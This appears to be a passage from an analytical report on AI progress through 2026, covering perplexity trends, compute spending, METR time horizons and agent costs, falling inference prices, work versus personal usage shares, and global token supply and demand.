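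The plateau is partly due to developers keeping their existing base models, rather than finding better ones impossible to train. According to IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904 and o3 scores 0.902, as one would expect if OpenAI kept applying RL to much the same base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses in Anthropic's records.

### What the perplexity record says about compute

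Perplexity fell in 2026, which is good evidence that base models improved but weak evidence that training runs got larger. OpenAI plotted its scores against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, outsiders can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and changes to the models and their training had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. If the two effects multiply, the total gain over six years was equivalent to using about 44 times the compute. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a frontier run, and the researchers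 tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the results may not apply to frontier models or harder questions.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. On LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research while quickly scaling up on chips it already had. If so, a good deal of the steep line reflects catching up, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake. This account also fits Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute, but it doesn't show how much more.

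Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. The news report on Kaplan's article compares it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

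GPT-4.5 scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of its better base model. RL and longer answers added 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan makes this objection to Pachocki's proposal, and he also worries that such a limit would push developers towards more RL.

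The mismatch also appears in 2026, but in the other direction. Perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction, broke its trend and improved seven times faster, while two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

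### Where the compute goes

Even a complete record of final training runs would cover only a small part of the compute developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Final training runs accounted for $500 million, or 7% of the total, while experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for about two thirds.

These numbers come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents list $1 billion a year for research compute, a cost spread over several years, but don't give the number of years. Epoch assumed two, which puts the actual research spending at $2 billion. If the period was four years, R&D compute cost $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs falls from 10% to 7%. The numbers exclude Microsoft's own spending on running OpenAI's models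 in products like Copilot.

Denain and Wu found shares of 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, which had much smaller R&D compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million. A follower may need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share is not, since it is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, for which Epoch's cost estimates range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

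OpenAI's total computing capacity is easier to follow, because the company has disclosed how much power its chips use: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power grew about ninefold in two years and computing capacity about 17-fold, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

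A lab with more chips doesn't necessarily do larger final training runs. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's median estimates, Anthropic had 1.2 million, and Meta's AI lab had 1 million. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, had about 615,000, the fewest of the five labs, yet Grok 4 had the largest known training run.

OpenAI's compute spending also shifted from research toward inference. Its plan to spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. About half of that went to inference, compared with about a quarter of the budget the year before. Inference spending therefore grew more than fourfold in 2025, while R&D compute spending less than doubled.

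### Different meanings of training-compute growth

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | since 2020 | about 5× |
| Final-run compute of most leading models | 2023 to 2025 | under 1.6× |
| RL compute, o1 to o3 | four months | 10× in that time |
| OpenAI's spending on R&D compute | 2024 to 2025 | 1.8× |
| OpenAI's spending on inference | 2024 to 2025 | over 4× |
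| OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents | 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
| OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts | 2023 to 2025 | about 3× |

The choice among these measures can reverse a conclusion about returns. Judged by the final training run alone, GPT-5 looks much more efficient than GPT-4.5, because it was better at most useful tasks and its run was smaller. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by 80% over the same period, and some of that spending went toward developing the methods that made the smaller run possible. If only RL is counted, o3's improvement over o1 took ten times the compute, although RL was still a small part of the total.

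R&D compute is probably the most useful of these measures for forecasting the next model, because it includes failed experiments and is harder to shrink by moving work from one training stage to another. A rival copying a finished method needs to pay for little more than the final run. Inference compute is the relevant measure for useful work, and OpenAI's inference budget grew more than twice as fast as its research budget in 2025.

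## The cost of completing tasks as agents improve

The amount a company spends on running models doesn't show how much work it gets for the money. Working that out requires measuring how large a task agents can complete and how much each task costs. METR has published figures for task size since March 2025. Costs have been harder to measure, and Ord and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree about whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people they might replace.

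### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because models were mastering individual benchmarks ever faster, and benchmark scores gave no common scale for comparing early and recent models.

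The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

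**p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)**

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 2 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Task lengths in METR's set are measured in hours of human work. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than humans do. The humans are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

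An agent with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for a second attempt therefore helps with only some of the failures.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last row comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

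| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's estimate) | about 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, but growth has been faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

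The most recent figures in the table are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January, but it still contained few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the judgment tasks than on coding, and that when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

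The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An hourly cost calculated from them would be wrong by the same factor, though comparisons between models would still hold.

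The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons took relatively little improvement in the models, which have since had to improve more for each doubling.

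Real work is often messier than METR's tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026.

### Why the headline figures ignore cost

METR's headline figures are meant to show the best a model can do regardless of cost, so METR gives each agent enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising. Some models need nearly all of those tokens to reach their best performance, while others need only a small fraction. When Ord asked METR for its cost data in 2025, it warned him that total spending would therefore be a poor measure of the spending needed to reach that performance.

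In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord pointed out that since GPT-2, model size had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 400 million times more computation per task, while time horizons grew only a few thousandfold, from seconds to hours. The 400 million figure is too high because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Better algorithms and cheaper chips have also offset much of the cost. Still, agents with long time horizons could easily be expensive to run, which the time horizon alone doesn't show.

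Ord measures this cost with the hourly cost, which is the cost of having a model attempt a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. If it costs $20 for a model with a two-hour horizon to attempt a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10.

### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

METR published one chart that shows how time horizons rise with spending, on its page about GPT-5. Both axes are logarithmic, with dollars along the bottom and the time horizon up the side. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left.

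For each model, Ord found the line that just touches its curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point where they meet, which he calls the sweet spot. Before that point, spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less. Further along, he marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this cut-off is arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves look flat.

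| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Cost per human-hour of task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Its limit, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as cheap as Grok 4 at its best. The figures imply that GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so tasks 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its limit, o3 cost about $525 for work an engineer would do for $180, and it failed half the time.

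Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on growth in inference compute that can't continue. If so, practical uses of agents will fall further behind the headline time horizons.

Ord acknowledges substantial caveats. His chart covers only a handful of models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate trend lines. METR had apparently estimated the prices of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive model, so their true costs may be several times lower. A similar METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Some agents also didn't submit their answers until their budget had nearly run out, which makes it hard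 to tell where their curves flatten.

Dividing spending by the time horizon creates a further problem. The horizontal axis of METR's chart shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most successful runs cost much less. Raising the limit mainly lets the agent finish a few very long tasks, and those successes raise the fitted curve and with it the 50% horizon. Ord's method then divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about two hours. In METR's published data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29 at list prices, but the spending limit had to exceed $10 before the model's horizon reached that range.

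### Larger tasks and heavier spending

Even if Ord's numbers were exact, a rising cost per task could have two causes, which Redwood Research distinguishes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Agents may be doing larger tasks, for which a human would also charge more, or they may cost more relative to what a human would charge for the same task.

In an invented example, a model does two-hour tasks for $20, and its successor does six-hour tasks. A human engineer charges $120 an hour.

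| | Task length | Cost per task | Cost per human-hour | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 hours | $20 | $10 | 8% |
| New model, cost triples | 6 hours | $60 | $10 | 8% |
| New model, cost rises ninefold | 6 hours | $180 | $30 | 25% |

If cost triples along with task length, the hourly cost stays the same, and this can continue with later models. If cost rises ninefold while task length triples, the hourly cost triples. Two more such steps would bring it to $270, more than twice the engineer's rate. Only the second kind of growth has a limit, because few buyers will pay more for an agent than for a person who does the job as well.

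Redwood expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, much as a human's do, and then faster as the task approaches the limit of the agent's ability. With a better model, costs stay proportional for longer tasks. On that view, most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. Redwood allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more compute relative to the human cost.

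The graphs in the post use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but can't show which kind of growth occurred. Finding out would require the cost of individual runs, including failed ones, for a series of models on tasks close to each model's time horizon. Ideally, every model would use the same software and try to keep costs down. A comment quoted alongside Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes a simple check of whether inference costs double faster than time horizons.

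METR's published runs are fairly close to the evidence needed, and they support Redwood's position. For recent models, the median successful run on a task near the time horizon costs roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and that share has not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even if a run counts as a success only when it costs less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons have still doubled about every three months since 2024.

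Agents probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for them, so the 3% figure is likely too low for a typical task. Including failed runs raises the cost for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, but doesn't create an upward trend. The dollar amounts are estimates based on total token counts and list prices, and the software around the models differed. But these errors could hide a rise in hourly cost as steep as Ord feared only if they grew from one model to the next.

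When inference costs 3% as much as human labor, checking the agent's work may cost more than running it. Suppose an agent attempts tasks that would take an engineer two hours and cost $240, and half its attempts succeed. Each attempt costs about $7, so each success costs about $14. If the engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, that adds $60 per success. Free tokens would cut the $74 total by only $14, whereas a 100% success rate would halve it.

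Compute per human-hour, the last factor in the identity for useful work, can rise even if agents still cost the same share of what humans cost. When chips get cheaper, the same $7 buys more compute.

### When a human becomes the cheaper choice

Later measurements suggest that newer models improve on older ones mainly by completing tasks the older ones couldn't and by being more reliable, and less by being more efficient. METR (2026) quotes this finding from McFadyen and colleagues in a review of ways to include cost in measures of ability. The review also quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which had limited agents to 2.5 million tokens in one evaluation. Without the limit, the agents succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a time horizon.

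Some tasks have no pass mark, and spending more always improves the result somewhat. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for these tasks called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the human for larger ones. The calculation includes the cost of running experiments, which can far exceed the cost of the agent's tokens.

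METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve on records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that people need very roughly 16 hours to cut the training time by 1%, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

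Six models then worked on the problem alone, each with up to $10,000 and five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that METR could confirm by retesting. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%.

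If an agent does better than a human with $1,000, a developer can't extend that advantage simply by running it ten times. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, so once one run has found them, later runs have less left to find. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with settings, though he would have accepted about 70% of the ideas and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

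The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. The expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 is $3,300, but it would fall to $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less on them, but doubts that it would have raised the best speed the agents reached.

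So Ord's account of diminishing returns fits this kind of work well. The newer models kept improving roughly with the logarithm of spending, well into the thousands of dollars, while human progress stayed close to proportional to spending. But the range of budgets in which agents are the better choice grew from nothing for GPT-5 to thousands of dollars for models released less than a year later. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the range has probably grown since. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a researcher who uses an agent for the parts it does well might do better than either would alone.

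### Falling prices and rising bills

While the best agents take on larger tasks, the price of any given ability is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports an average fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, and derives Epoch AI's figure of 13-fold a year from it. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. This method accounts for both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token.

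In the best-known example, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a drop that Tabarrok (2026) calculates as roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. This drop is far from typical, since a price that falls 13-fold a year would fall only about 47-fold in 18 months.

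The average also combines a fast early decline with a slower later one. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports from the same study that prices fell by 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would reduce prices 75-fold and the second slightly less than fivefold. On some tests, the price stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

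Claude Opus 5.5 is a recent case from outside the study. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* cites Anthropic's statement that it matches the larger Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks and costs less than its predecessor, Opus 5. The article also cites Epoch's warning that developers may tune models for particular tests, in which case the price of real work has fallen more slowly than the price of a test score. Price also doesn't measure compute, because newer chips and thinner profit margins can make an answer cheaper even if the model does the same amount of calculation.

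Users' bills may nevertheless rise, because they move on to harder tasks. Suppose the best agent this year does two-hour tasks for $20 each. A year later, a company that still gives agents two-hour tasks pays about $1.50 for each, a 13-fold drop. But time horizons have grown eightfold, so the best agent can now do 16-hour tasks. If it still costs $10 per human-hour, a company that always gives agents the hardest work they can do now pays $160 per task, eight times as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found the same pattern. A fixed level of ability got dramatically cheaper, while the best available performance required ever more spending.

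Falling prices also limit how long an ability stays too expensive to use. If a new model can do a task, but at ten times the price buyers will pay, the task becomes affordable in about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, or about 17 months if they fall fivefold. The delay stays the same across generations as long as each new ability starts out equally overpriced. For practical use to keep falling further behind, as Ord expects, new abilities would have to start at increasingly large multiples of the affordable price. If that multiple tripled every year while prices fell 13-fold, the delay would grow by about five months a year. METR's published runs show no rise in this multiple so far, at least for software tasks that a program can check.

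## How inference compute divides between consumer and work use

METR's cost figures describe software tasks that someone would otherwise pay an engineer to do. Much inference goes to other things, such as recipes, medical questions, travel plans and role-playing games. The second factor in the identity for useful work is the share of inference compute spent on productive tasks. No leading developer publishes that share. The available studies give shares of messages, conversations or tokens, which can differ greatly for the same traffic.

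### Where the line falls

Consumer use means use for personal purposes outside paid work, whoever pays for the account. Work use therefore includes a freelancer drafting a client proposal on a free ChatGPT account, and an employee planning a holiday on the company's account counts as consumer use.

Homework is harder to classify, but it counts as consumer use because nobody pays the student, even if what the student learns raises output at work years later. OpenAI's researchers classify it the same way, because their "work" label covers only paid work. Anthropic puts coursework in its own category, so its "personal" figures are lower than OpenAI's would be for the same conversations.

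Automatic search summaries are even harder to classify as consumer or work use, because users don't request them. Google writes them both for a plumber looking up a part for work and for someone looking up film times. The main usage studies don't cover these summaries, although they may be one of the world's largest sources of tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) names Google as probably the biggest producer of tokens because of them.

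An agent run that an engineer discards still counts as work use, because the engineer started it for the job. It produces no useful work, but the identity already accounts for that through the share of attempts accepted, so also removing discarded runs from the productive share would subtract them twice.

Consumer use still has value when it doesn't raise any employer's output, as when a parent finally understands a child's fractions homework. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) think the effect of AI on life outside work is about as large as its effect on paid work, and possibly larger. They cite an estimate that it was worth at least $97 billion to Americans in 2024.

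### What the usage studies count

That study, a working paper by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, is the most detailed account of how ordinary people use a chatbot. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and took one message from each. They then used a language model to classify whether the user was doing paid work, based on the message and some of the text before it. The sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans but excludes business accounts, users under 18, logged-out users and those who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

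Work's share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but personal messages grew eightfold to 1.9 billion. Most of the fall came from existing users changing what they asked for rather than from new users with different habits.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the work with messages up to September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives the work share for that month as 32.2%, based on a million sampled messages. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) had reported a steady decline up to December 2025. The rise from 27% in the earlier dataset is weak evidence of a recovery, because the two datasets differ by about as much for the same month. For mid-2025, requests for information made up 24% of messages in the paper and 18.3% in the new data,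 although both used the same classifier instructions. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for this gap in OpenAI's release.

People use Claude.ai more for work than for personal tasks. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) reported that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of winter holidays. That leaves work at about 46% in both months. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of for one week per report. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, both in ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. It was lower in the coding agent Claude Code and in requests that other companies' software sends directly to Claude.

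The largest study by volume uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The researchers could see each request's time, model and length, but not its text. An automatic classifier assigned topics based on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. By this measure, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by November. The 11% is less certain because consistent topic labels began only in May.

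Entertainment is also a large part of OpenRouter's traffic. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens on open models, which anyone can download and run. Those models handled about a third of all traffic by late 2025, so roleplay on open models alone made up roughly a sixth of OpenRouter's tokens.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | June 2025 | Messages on individual ChatGPT plans | 27% work |
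| OpenAI | September 2026 | Messages on individual ChatGPT plans | 32% work |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Conversations on Claude.ai | about 46% work |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | over 50% programming |

The last row is only an approximate work share, because the classifier recorded topics rather than purposes. Topics don't separate hobby programming from work, or paid fiction writing from leisure.

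Coding best shows why the figures differ. Coding help made up only 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The ChatGPT data exclude all enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. OpenRouter's customers, by contrast, are largely developers. The unit of measurement also matters, because coding takes up a larger share of tokens than of requests. Coding requests on OpenRouter often contain more than 20,000 input tokens, while the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens.

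OpenRouter is also small. The OpenRouter study covers 100 trillion tokens, which Google processes in about a day, at about 1.2 billion a second.

### Requests, tokens and compute

Suppose a provider handles 90 personal chats of 1,000 tokens each and 10 work-related agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each. Work makes up 10% of the requests but about 92% of the tokens, because the chats total 90,000 tokens and the agent tasks total 1,000,000.

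Another reason message counts understate agent use is that people delegate more work to an agent with each message. Anthropic finds that when people use Claude's chat or Cowork to write a blog post, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt.

Token counts are a better guide to compute than message counts, but they are still imperfect because not all tokens take the same computing time. A model reads input in parallel but writes output one token at a time, fetching data from memory at each step, so an input token takes less time than an output token. It takes even less if the system has stored the results of reading the same text earlier (caching). Agents repeatedly reread the same files, so most of their tokens are input that takes relatively little computing time. To estimate what coding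 agents cost, Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, with 80% of the input charged at the lower price for cached text.

Model size has the opposite effect, because larger models use proportionally more compute per token and people tend to give work to large models. Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, handles 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that requests to its largest reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests per user rose only 1.4-fold, so counting requests would miss most of the shift toward larger models.

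Generating video can use more compute than everything else combined. A video model typically processes all the frames of a clip together, many times over, so a few seconds of video can take far more compute than a long written answer.

The next table applies these corrections one after another to the 100 requests. It assumes that half of each chat is output and that 96% of each agent task is input. An output token costs as much as five input tokens, and cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input. These prices, like the size of the video, are invented.

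| Measure | Personal use | Agent tasks | Work share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Tokens | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 92% |
| Cost, with output at five times input | 270,000 | 1,160,000 | 81% |
| …and 80% of the agents' input cached | 270,000 | 468,800 | 63% |
| …and the agents' model five times as large | 270,000 | 2,344,000 | 90% |
| …and one personal video costing 2,000,000 | 2,270,000 | 2,344,000 | 51% |

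So a single video moves the work share from 90% to 51%, although it adds only one request.

The real ChatGPT figures are just as sensitive. With work at 32% of messages, it would make up half of the tokens if the average work message used 2.1 times as many tokens as the average personal one, which seems plausible. On Claude, conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as that median. Personal conversations produce explanations 25% of the time, compared with 9% for work conversations. Anthropic measured token counts only for work conversations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

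One company's employees can use a substantial fraction of the tokens that hundreds of millions of individual ChatGPT users do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 2 trillion a day. In June 2025, around 700 million individual ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day. If each message and its answer used 1,000 tokens, those users used 2.6 trillion tokens a day, about 30% more than Meta's staff. If each used 6,400, the average on OpenRouter, they used about 17 trillion a day, and Meta's staff used about an eighth as many. The Meta and ChatGPT figures come from different dates, and Meta's tokens were probably mostly cheap input.

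### Token supply and demand

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce and how fast demand was growing. To estimate supply, it assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were running the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6. It calculated how long the chips would need for the arithmetic and for moving data, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real test runs.

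The number of tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on how much text the model has to read. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000, as in a long coding session, only 500 million. If input is counted too, the total falls from about 180 billion tokens a second for the shortest requests to about 65 billion for the longest. A token in a very long agent session therefore takes nearly three times as much capacity as one in a short request, at least without caching.

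For a fixed model and request length, capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year. The demand figure comes from Google's traffic and from an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View, which puts the world total at about 5 billion input and output tokens a second.

Epoch AI also extrapolated from the heaviest users. Meta's total implies about 1 million output tokens a day per employee. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI every day. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest request lengths, the chips in the estimate would struggle to supply that.

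These proxies have serious weaknesses, most of which Epoch acknowledges. The totals don't show which models produced the tokens or how many were input tokens. Prices changed during the period, which affected demand. Apple's $300 is a ceiling and may be far above what a typical engineer spends.

The comparison with the longest requests also uses two different ratios of input to output tokens. Epoch assumed 25 to 1 when it converted Meta's and Apple's use into output, but the capacity of 500 million output tokens a second assumes 128 to 1. At 128 to 1, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would contain only a fifth as much output. At 25 to 1, the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second, more than the highest estimate of engineers' demand. These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that the world was short of capacity at the end of 2025. Real capacity could also be higher or lower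 than the estimate, which leaves out 60% of the world's computing power but assumes that the rest is used only for inference.

The two growth rates also can't be compared directly, because one holds the model fixed and the other doesn't. Google's tenfold growth is in tokens it actually served, so it evidently had enough computing capacity. If capacity worldwide grew 3.4-fold and the chips were equally busy throughout, compute per token must have fallen by about two thirds. Epoch thinks smaller and more efficient models made much of this growth possible. Tokens can therefore grow tenfold with a much smaller rise in compute, and brief search summaries could account for much of that token growth without a comparable rise in work.

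### Compute that the leading developers don't use

A company can run out of chips even when the world has enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it.

The estimate depends on how long new chips take to start working. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Depending on the delay, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had around 20–30% of the running capacity, and the labs at Google and Meta had very roughly another 15%. Epoch calls this work more tentative than its usual data, and the numbers for Google and Meta are especially rough because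 both companies divide their chips among many uses.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, take up much of the rest. Outside estimates suggest that these systems used about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. Smaller developers, companies that run open models, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics probably account for most of the remainder, though Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

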